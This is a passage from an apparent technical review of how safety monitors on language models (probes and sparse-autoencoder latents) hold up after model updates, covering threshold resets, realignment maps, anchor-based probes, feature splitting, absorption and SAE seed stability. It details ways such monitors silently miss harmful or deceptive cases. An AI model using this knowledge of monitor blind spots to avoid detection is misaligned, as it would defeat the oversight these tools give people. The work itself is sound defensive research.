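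Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate after realignment, without changing the threshold *T*, and got a very different result. They fitted the maps on the 1,000 stored harmless prompts originally used to set *T*, and counted a rate as off target if it differed from 1% by more than a factor of 1.5. With the ridge map, all 27 monitors were off target (nine in each of two groups of public updates and nine in Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes). With the Procrustes map, 13 were off target (six, four and three, in the same order). Every probe met Duan's AUROC criteria, whether or not it had been realigned.

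In the second group, the untouched monitor's false-positive rate had stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its old value in six of nine cells, so the ridge map spoiled six rates that needed no repair.

One likely reason is the small number of prompts. An activation in Mistral-7B has 4,096 entries, but 1,000 prompts can show how at most 1,000 directions correspond. The ridge map discards the other directions and whatever they contributed to the score. When Shire and Kim fitted the ridge map on the probe's own training prompts and 1,000 additional harmful ones, it did at least as well as leaving the monitor unchanged in all seven updates. But they had also predicted how much each map would narrow the spread of the scores, and they were wrong, so this explanation is incomplete.

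After Procrustes alignment, a shift and a stretch of the harmless scores accounted for the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. A lab can correct this kind of error by moving the threshold.

### Setting the threshold again

To reset the threshold, a lab needs the text of the harmless prompts used to set the old one, not just their stored scores. It runs the prompts through the new version, scores them with the old probe, and sets *T* from the new scores by the same 1% rule.

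In the nine cells of Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh harmless prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02. It also worked for a small nonlinear probe, though they report only that the rate came within a factor of two of its target.

These ranges are averages over many random splits of the prompts, but a lab re-sets its threshold only once. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, chance alone can put the true rate from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Storing more prompts would narrow this range.

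The method assumes that the stored prompts resemble the harmless prompts the monitor will meet. *The Base Case*, the anonymous submission on OLMo-3 and Apertus, found that re-setting the threshold on prompts from a different population left the rate off target. A lab must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, since the new threshold depends entirely on them.

Restoring the false-positive rate doesn't show that the alarm still catches harmful prompts, because the rate is calculated only from harmless ones. In the earlier bell-curve example, an update moved the harmless scores from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The re-set threshold is 0.5 + 2.326 × 1.2 = 3.29. If the same shift and stretch moved the harmful scores from mean 3 to mean 4.1, the alarm catches 75% of harmful prompts, as it did before the update. If the harmful scores stayed where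 they were, it catches only 39%. The false-positive rate is 1% in both cases, and nobody can tell from the harmless prompts which case applies.

In seven of the nine cells in Shire and Kim's results, the re-set monitor caught about as many harmful prompts as before the update, or more. The two exceptions were both for Mistral-7B's update from base to assistant, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other.

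Instead of stored prompts, a lab can use live traffic, which is readily available and always up to date. It measures what share of traffic reached *T* before the update, then chooses the new threshold so that the same share reaches it afterward. This worked well in Shire and Kim's tests when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target on one dataset, and the monitor caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

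Another shortcut is to correct the probe's input. Before applying *w*, Shire and Kim's probe rescales each entry of the activation using the average and spread from its training prompts, half of which were harmful. Recomputing these numbers on the new version worked fairly well with the original mix of prompts, with rates of 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With 99% harmless traffic, the rates were 4.7 to 24 times the target, and recomputing was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cells. The average of mostly harmless traffic is close to the typical harmless prompt, whereas the old average was about halfway between harmless and harmful. Subtracting the new average therefore pushes harmless prompts towards the harmful side.

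### Comparing each text with fixed anchors

Realignment needs a new map for each update. Bakker and Louizos avoid this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* by changing what the probe takes as input. They choose a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and run them through the model. For any other text, they compute the angle between its activation *u* and each anchor's activation *v*:

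angle = arccos(*u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖))

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, no matter how many dimensions the activations have. The probe is trained on these lists. Using it on another model requires running the same anchors through that model once and computing the angles there.

A rotation doesn't change the angles between a request's activation and the anchors' activations. Suppose a request has activation (3, 1) and two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles are 18.4° and 71.6°. After the 90-degree turn, the request is at (−1, 3) and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles are the same. Other changes, such as stretching some directions more than others, alter the angles, so the method assumes that the angles between texts' activations are similar in the two models.

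Bakker and Louizos also avoid having to match layers between models by joining the activations from all layers into one list before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 131,072 entries, which the anchors reduce to a few hundred.

Their most striking result comes from three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two answers to an exam question was correct, and the table gives the probe's AUROC.

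| Probe trained on | Applied to 1B | Applied to 8B | Applied to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the smallest model did almost as well on the largest model as a probe trained there, and much better than it did on the smallest model itself. Its score on the smallest model was apparently limited by that model's knowledge of the answers, not by the probe. A probe moved from the largest model to the smallest did barely better than chance. Bakker and Louizos suggest that large models rely on finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. Upgrades usually replace a weaker model with a stronger one, which is the direction in which transfer worked well, but a lab that replaces a large model with a smaller, cheaper one would have to transfer its probe in the direction that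 worked poorly.

Safety monitors transferred less well than probes that predict exam answers. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to detect whether the model's own response was unsafe. On prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, AUROC fell from 0.949 for native anchored probes to 0.811 for transferred ones. At a 10% false-positive rate, the share of unsafe responses caught fell from 82% to 55%. Choosing the source model whose probes had transferred best to the other models raised that share to 64%.

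Transfer worked even less well on some newer models. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred BeaverTails probe scored 0.575, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.852. The 0.575 is very uncertain because only 1.5% of the model's responses were unsafe. Transfer also failed in a test with better data, where a probe for correct mathematical solutions scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.787 for one trained on that model. In both cases the model contained the information, but in an arrangement that the transferred probe could not use.

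For ordinary fine-tuning, anchors look more promising. After small LoRA and QLoRA updates that taught two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, standard probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUROC, while anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.042. Some of this advantage may come from combining layers, since the anchored probes used six layers and each standard probe used one. On the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes did worse than standard probes.

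For the probes that combined layers, running the anchors through the updated model again often made no difference and sometimes nearly doubled the loss. These AUROC results don't show whether a threshold still works after the move, so an anchored monitor needs its threshold reset like any other.

### What labels add

A lab that kept its labelled prompts can sometimes retrain a probe without new labels. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so the lab can run the same prompts through the new version and train a new probe with the old labels. It needs new labels when the property concerns the model's own behavior, such as whether a response is unsafe or deceptive, because the new version gives different responses. Bakker and Louizos used a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to label each model's responses.

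The benefit of retraining depends on what the update damaged. Duan's retrained probes recovered nearly all of a substantial loss, but so did realignment. In Shire and Kim's tests, updates hardly damaged the ranking, and retraining typically changed AUROC by less than 0.01. Resetting the threshold was the useful repair there, and a retrained probe would need a new threshold anyway because its scores are on a new scale. In *Fighting the Drift*, the anonymous submission on post-training stages, realignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe, but it sometimes still fell short and sometimes did worse than the unchanged old probe.

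More importantly, labelled harmful examples let a lab measure what the monitor misses. An update might weaken the internal signal for harm, so harmful and harmless scores move closer together. Shire and Kim describe a test by Varshney on constructed scores, in which re-fitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a plain shift but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal. They also cite an anonymous proof that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can give calibrated probabilities after every update. Two updates can produce the same overall distribution of scores with the harmful prompts in different parts of it, and a lab can distinguish them only with labels.

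## What would make two features the same feature?

To check whether a monitor still reads the same feature after an update, a lab needs to define "the same". Researchers use at least four definitions. Two latents might count as the same feature if they point in the same direction, if they fire on the same inputs, if removing either one changes the model's output in the same way, or if people would describe them in the same words. These definitions often agree, but they can give opposite answers.

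### Formulas for direction, firing and effect

Suvorikova and colleagues give formulas for applying the first three criteria to two latents from different SAEs on the same layer of one model. Latent 1 has a unit-length direction *d*₁ and a strength *z*₁ that varies from token to token, and latent 2 has *d*₂ and *z*₂.

Direction similarity is the cosine of the two decoder directions, which for directions of length 1 is just the dot product:

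direction similarity = *d*₁·*d*₂

Firing similarity compares the strengths over many tokens:

firing similarity = E[*z*₁*z*₂] / √(E[*z*₁²] E[*z*₂²])

where E means the average over inputs. The result is 1 if the two strengths are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire on the same token. If latent 1 has strengths 2, 0 and 1 on three tokens and latent 2 has strengths 1, 0 and 2, the similarity is (2 + 0 + 2)/√(5 × 5) = 0.8. The formula doesn't subtract the average strengths first, so two latents that fire steadily on almost everything score high even if the small variations in their strengths are unrelated.

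For the effect on the output, let *F* be the rest of the model, which turns an activation *h* into an output such as the scores for the next token. Removing latent 1 changes the output by

*e*₁ = *F*(*h* − *z*₁*d*₁) − *F*(*h*)

and the effect similarity is

effect similarity = E[*e*₁·*e*₂] / √(E‖*e*₁‖² E‖*e*₂‖²)

A value of −1 means that removing the two latents pushes the output in opposite directions.

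A lab can measure direction similarity between two versions of a model only if the versions share coordinates or the lab has fitted a map between them. Effect similarity requires comparable outputs, such as scores over the same vocabulary. Firing similarity requires only running both versions on the same texts, although if the tokenizer has changed, the lab has to compare firing strengths per text instead of per token.

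### How the criteria can disagree

Direction similarity and firing similarity can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two constructions. In the first, all activations lie along a single direction *g* and differ only in size. Two latents with direction *g* can reconstruct them, one firing when the size is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2. Their direction similarity is 1, but their firing similarity is 0 because they never fire together. In the second, every activation is a multiple of *g*₁ + *g*₂, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are at right angles. One latent adds *g*₁ and the other adds *g*₂, always with equal strength, so their direction similarity is 0 and their firing similarity is 1.

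The proof shows only what the definitions allow. A plain encoder, which takes a weighted sum and sets negative results to zero, couldn't produce the first pattern exactly, because a latent's strength can't rise with the size of the activation and then drop to zero. In real SAEs, the two criteria often nearly agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Among pairs with a direction similarity above 0.5, direction similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in firing similarity.

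The effect on the output depends on both direction and firing. The relationship is exact if the rest of the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix *J* and perhaps adds a constant. Removing latent 1 then changes the output by −*z*₁*Jd*₁. Because *J* is the same for every input, it can be taken out of the averages, which leaves

effect similarity = firing similarity × cos(*Jd*₁, *Jd*₂)

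The second factor is the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. If the firing similarity is 0.8 and this cosine is 0.5, the effect similarity is their product, 0.4. Since a cosine is never above 1, two latents can't be more alike in their effects than in their firing.

The transformed cosine can be very different from the original one. Suppose two latents have directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), so their cosine is 0.98. If the first entry has no effect on the later layers, only 0.1 and −0.1 remain, and the transformed cosine is −1. The two latents would then have exactly opposite effects, even if they always fired together. The formula is an approximation because the later layers of real models aren't linear. The approximation gets worse the more strongly the latents fire and the more nonlinear the later layers are.

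Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses a measure that is cheaper to compute because it stops before the later layers. It takes the difference between what the two latents add to the activations, and divides its squared size by the squared size of what the first latent adds:

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the direction similarity, *ρ* is the firing similarity, and *r* is the overall strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. Li accepts an error of up to 0.25. If *c* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and the strengths are equal, the error is 0.38, which is over the limit even though both similarities are high. If *c* and *ρ* are both 1 but the second latent fires at half the strength of the first, the error is exactly 0.25. Neither similarity reflects this difference in strength.

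### Splitting

The criteria so far compare one latent with another, but a latent in one SAE may have no single counterpart in a second. In splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless if a lab notices it, because the lab can add the narrower latents back together, but an automatic search might find only one of them.

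Suppose an old latent fires on requests for explosives, and a new SAE has one latent for home-made explosives and one for military ones. Together they fire on exactly the same tokens as the old latent, with the same strengths, but never both at once. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how much each latent contributes by its energy, which is the average of its squared strength. If the old latent has energy *m* and one part has energy *m*₁, then E[*z*₁*z*₂] is also *m*₁, because the product is zero wherever that part is silent. The firing similarity is therefore

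*m*₁ / √(*m* × *m*₁) = √(*m*₁/*m*)

If a latent splits into two parts with 80% and 20% of its energy, their similarities to the original are √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45. A search with the commonly used cutoff of 0.7 finds the larger part and misses the smaller one. The lab would report that it had found the old feature, but its alarm would no longer respond to a fifth of the old signal. If the latent had split into three equal parts, each would score √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, and the lab would wrongly conclude that the feature was gone.

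### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent remains, but a more specific latent fires in its place on some inputs. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with a latent that fires on most words starting with S. It didn't fire on "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers deleted the S component from its direction, removing it made little difference.

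Absorption happens because training rewards sparsity. Suppose a general feature and a specific one both have strength 1, in directions at right angles. An SAE that represents them separately needs two latents with a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing diagonally between them can add the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to total strength, so using the single latent incurs a smaller penalty. In a simulation with known features, Chanin and colleagues found that the general latent's direction still matched the general feature perfectly, even though the latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present. A comparison of directions would have missed this failure to activate.

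They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider or sparser SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

A lab could easily overlook a gap of that size. Suppose the old explosives latent fires on every compound, but the new one does not fire on a compound that accounts for 5% of the energy. The firing similarity is √0.95, or about 0.97, yet an alarm built on the new latent misses every request about that compound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, describes a way to look for such gaps. A researcher trains a linear probe for the concept and searches for inputs on which the probe responds strongly but the latent does not fire. If another latent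 fires on those inputs and its direction resembles the probe's, absorption is the likely cause.

### Letting one latent have several partners

A one-to-one assignment gives each old latent a single partner, so it cannot represent a split. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which is like filling holes from piles of earth with the least total work. Each old latent is a pile and each new latent is a hole. The size of each, called its weight, is that latent's share of the total energy in its dictionary. Moving one unit of weight between two latents takes 2 × (1 − firing similarity) units of work, which is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for latents that never fire together.

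For example, an old dictionary might have two latents, explosives and recipes, each with weight 0.5. The new one has latents for home-made explosives (0.4), military explosives (0.1) and recipes (0.5). The lowest-cost plan moves the recipes weight to recipes at zero cost and splits the explosives weight between the two new explosives latents. The transported fraction is the share of a latent's weight that goes to a particular partner, here 80% to home-made explosives and 20% to military explosives. The costs per unit are 0.21 and 1.11, so the total cost is 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 1.11, or about 0.20. Unlike a search with a cutoff of 0.7, the plan includes both new explosives latents.

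If a specific latent has absorbed 20% of a general latent's energy, the best plan in a simplified model with only those latents sends 20% of the general latent's weight to the specific one.

The fractions need to be read in both directions. In one test, Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on a very small model that writes children's stories. One latent from each of two SAEs had "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The rest came from other latents. Someone who looked only at the first number would have concluded the two were almost the same.

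A high fraction doesn't prove a match either. The calculation must assign all of a latent's weight, so even a latent with no real counterpart gets partners, and a lab has to check the transport cost. In a full dictionary, many latents also compete for the same partners. The result depends on a setting that controls how evenly the calculation spreads the weight, and on the similarity measure that determines the transport costs. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case of absorption in which switching from firing similarity to effect similarity changes the best plan, so the fraction no longer measures how much the specific latent absorbed.

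The choice of texts also matters because a latent's weight comes from how strongly it fires on them. If a latent for a rare kind of harmful request never fires in the sample, its weight is zero and the plan cannot match it to anything. A lab that wants to track such a latent has to include texts that activate it.

### What an alarm needs, and what an intervention needs

An alarm built on a latent depends on how strongly the latent fires, so firing is the criterion that matters most for it. But firing similarity ignores scale, so the old threshold may not suit the new latent. It is also an average over whichever texts the lab used, and it mostly reflects the tokens where the latents fire strongly. A lab therefore also has to compare the two latents on the kinds of text the alarm is meant to catch, and near the threshold.

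Tsatsos's results on rotated directions suggest that a change of direction matters less for an alarm. But an alarm that relies on an absorbed latent can miss cases even if the latent's direction hasn't changed.

For an intervention, such as suppressing a latent to stop a harmful answer, the latent's effect on the output matters most, and what makes it fire can be a poor guide to that effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which influence the words it writes. One latent fired strongly on the word "primary", but amplifying it did nothing useful and eventually made the model repeat the word "school". *From Input to Output* (2026) describes latents whose effects are related to what makes them fire, but not identical to it. A latent that fires on text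 about tourism makes the model more likely to name places such as Malibu and Kauai, and one that fires on eligibility for programmes promotes words such as "apply" and "file". Effects can also vary with the prompt, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out, so a lab needs to test an intervention on more than one kind of input.

A feature's effect on the output also matters somewhat for alarms. An alarm for deception could work by reading something that contributes to the deception or something that merely tends to accompany it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates what a probe reads from what drives the model's answers. If a probe reads only an accompanying signal, an update could break the link between that signal and the behaviour without changing the signal itself. The old and new alarms would then give the same results on ordinary text,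 and both would miss the behaviour.

### Why a matching description is weak evidence

Researchers often use a language model to describe latents. It reads the texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent, and the description's score is the share of texts it classifies correctly. Since descriptions don't depend on coordinates or on the numbering of latents, they seem ideal for comparing versions.

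However, a good description doesn't show that a latent will recur. Paulo and Belrose found a latent described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description had a high score of 0.865. The latent's assigned partner in an SAE trained from another seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites earlier work in which latents from SAEs trained on networks with random weights also received plausible descriptions. Those networks had learned nothing, so a plausible description doesn't prove that a model has learned the concept.

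Descriptions also tend to be based on the texts that activate a latent most strongly, which show little about where it should fire but doesn't. "Words starting with S" is a reasonable description of the latent that didn't fire on "short", but a latent in another SAE could have the same description and fail to fire on a different set of words.

Descriptions contain some information about a feature's stability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, GPT-5 was given only the descriptions and classified latents with 88% accuracy as reappearing in nearly all retrained SAEs or in almost none. Descriptions of the unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. A lab can therefore use descriptions to help choose candidate matches, but it then has to check them by comparing when the features fire or what effects they have.

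### Is there always an answer?

All of these criteria are easier to apply if a model has a single correct list of features and SAEs find it. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its features can be broken down into smaller ones. They argue that SAEs do not produce a canonical list.

Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller SAEs are complete by adding latents from larger ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latent in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. They tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous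 people and words starting with a capital E. Larger SAEs may also merge features, such as by using a single latent for blue squares instead of one for blue and one for squares, because this keeps fewer latents active. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit the task. Their evidence that latents are not atomic is incomplete, since the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

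In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a large fixed dictionary, and that those features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation exactly with so few features at a time. No other exact dictionary can use fewer features per text, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many for some texts. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the features should still recover the most common ones.

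Their experiments partly support this. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs. Some broad features that splitting had removed came back at larger sizes. For example, a feature for words starting with "a" became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then easier again. It no longer became harder to find when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per text as the largest ones, which suggests that some splitting results from allowing too few active latents.

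The two sets of results are partly compatible. A small SAE can miss many features, as Leask and colleagues found, while most of the directions it does learn persist in larger SAEs. But Peng and colleagues compared SAEs on fixed models, so their results don't show that features persist when the model changes. Their theoretical guarantee also covers common features, so it is weakest for the features that matter most in safety monitoring. Requests for help with weapons, for example, are rare in most text.

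In other theoretical work, the answer depends on conditions that are hard to check. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that individual features can be recovered if they are sparse and the network has enough capacity for them, but generally can't be if it has too little. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers can't compare an SAE with a language model's true features because they have no list of them. They can only check whether repeated training runs agree. If the runs disagree, they can't all have found the true features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even calling a merged latent a mistake requires deciding what the SAE was supposed to recover.

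In some cases, an old latent may have no correct match among the new ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that many latents that don't recur individually lie in a region of the activation space that does recur. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane, one with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The direction (1, 0) has no close match in the second SAE, where the highest cosine similarity is 0.6, but the second SAE can still represent everything in the plane. A lab could match the two planes and train a probe inside the new one, even though neither new latent is the same as the old one.

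## How much do features differ when only the dictionary is retrained?

When a lab trains a new SAE for each version of its model, many latents will have no match in the new dictionary even if the update changed nothing, because SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different latents. This disagreement between seeds is the noise level for any comparison of versions. For example, if 40% of latents match between the old and new versions, but only 42% match between two SAEs trained on the old version, the comparison gives almost no evidence that the update changed the model's features.

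### Pairing two dictionaries

To count matches, researchers usually start with a one-to-one assignment of the latents in the two SAEs, based on direction similarity. Suppose two old latents, A and B, have these similarities to two new ones:

| | New latent 1 | New latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Taking the best pair first joins A to latent 1 and leaves B with latent 2, for a total similarity of 1.20. Joining A to latent 2 and B to latent 1 gives 1.65, the highest possible. With 32,768 latents, there are far too many assignments to try, but the Hungarian method finds the best one without trying them all. It uses costs, here 1 minus the similarity, so A's row is (0.10, 0.20) and B's is (0.15, 0.70). Subtracting the smallest entry in each row leaves (0, 0.10) and (0, 0.55). Doing the same for each column leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.45). Every assignment uses one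 entry from each row and column, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and don't change which is best. An assignment made up only of zeros must now be the best, and here that is A with 2 and B with 1. Larger tables usually need further adjustments before such an assignment appears. Li matched two SAEs with 6,144 latents each in under two seconds on an Apple M4 chip.

The assignment with the best total doesn't give every latent its best partner. A gets its second-best partner because B has no other good one. If the lab monitors A, the assignment would move the alarm to latent 2 even though latent 1 is closer, so the lab should also look up A's nearest neighbour. Over a whole dictionary, the choice of method hardly matters, since Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian method gave most latents their nearest neighbour.

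### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared between two SAEs if comparing encoders and comparing decoders both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M instead of two, the share of latents in a typical SAE that appeared in none of the others fell from nearly 60% to about 35%.

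The largest test, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, had a more favourable result. Researchers at T-Tech trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

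Papers that report much lower rates include *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) and *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Model | Where the cosine must reach 0.7 | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | Decoder | 75% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 | Decoder | 52–54% |
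| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder | 9–11% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | Encoder and decoder | Under 2% |

Part of the spread comes from the matching rule. In Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs, fewer than 2% of latents met the strict rule, but close to 10% matched on the decoder alone. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80, which is an average correlation between matched latents rather than a share above a cutoff. If half the latents matched perfectly and half at 0.6, the average would also be 0.80, but only 50% would pass a cutoff of 0.7.

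How many features reappear after retraining also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. An L1 SAE is trained with a penalty proportional to the latents' total strength. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With about 60 latents active per token, 9.8% of the latents in the TopK SAEs were unstable, compared with 0.3% in the L1 SAEs. But the L1 SAEs accounted for less of the variation in the activations (83% compared with 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more repeatable, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, discuss this conflict and mention one suggested explanation, that the SAEs had different numbers of dead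 latents (ones that never fire).

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs. In the T-Tech experiments, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Depth also made a large difference. With 16,384 latents, only 3% were unstable at layer 10 of GPT-2, compared with 22% at layer 4.

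Many SAEs are also undertrained for this purpose, even if they reconstruct activations well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but on Gemma-2-2B the share of strictly matched latents was only 2%. It rose to 29% at 50 million tokens. More training doesn't remove all of the disagreement. In the T-Tech runs, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

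Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries converge as the data grow if, among other conditions, training reaches the best possible solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. The second condition can fail for some data. One proof of that condition, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, requires each feature to be active on two inputs that share no other active feature. If a feature for explosives were active only when one for chemistry was, it would have no such pair of inputs, and different SAEs could divide the two concepts differently.

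### Measuring the noise level for one latent

The rates vary too much for a lab to take its noise level from a published figure. It has to train at least two SAEs on the old version with the same settings it will use on the new one, and apply the same matching rule when comparing the old SAEs with each other and with the new one.

Agreement between SAEs can look better than it is when they start from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared starting point. If a lab reuses its old seed for the new model version's SAE, the two SAEs may also match more often, and a noise level measured with different seeds is then the wrong baseline.

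The other is the position of the activations. Cosine similarity measures angles from zero, so if all activations are far from zero in one direction, vectors near them have a high cosine similarity. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters, and the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to almost zero when they subtracted the average activation. This affects SAEs whose directions stay close to the average.

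A lab that monitors one latent also needs that latent's own reappearance rate. If a latent reappears in 98% of retrained SAEs on the old version but is missing from the new version's SAE, retraining alone would cause that absence only 2% of the time. If its rate is 50%, its absence is almost no evidence of a change. Estimating the rate takes many runs. A latent that reappears in all of five retrained SAEs could still have a true rate of only 55%, since a latent with that rate would reappear in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

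Safety latents may reappear less often than average when the dictionary is retrained, because they often concern rare requests. In the T-Tech experiments, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that frequent, clear features usually reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot.

### Which latents matter to the model

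Unstable latents would matter less if the model's behaviour depended little on what they capture. To test this, the T-Tech researchers set groups of latents to zero and measured how much this worsened the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions when it used that reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage.

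SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few latents that reappeared across seeds. Reappearance therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one better than scores for automatic descriptions of latents, which can be high for both.

However, the latents with the largest individual effects can be the least repeatable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 latents chosen at random.

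The cause was a single direction along which activations vary far more than along any other, accounting for 99.9% of the variation in the worst case. An SAE can rebuild such a signal in many ways. For example, one latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 6 reproduces the signal (6, 0), but so do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5, because their second entries cancel. Training a TopK SAE doesn't favor the single latent as long as the SAE stays within its limit on active latents, so different seeds produce different combinations. Removing the first of the two latents leaves (3, −4). This error is large, and much of it is in the second entry, which should be zero. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two parts of the damage, 88% to 100% of it came from this loss of cancellation.

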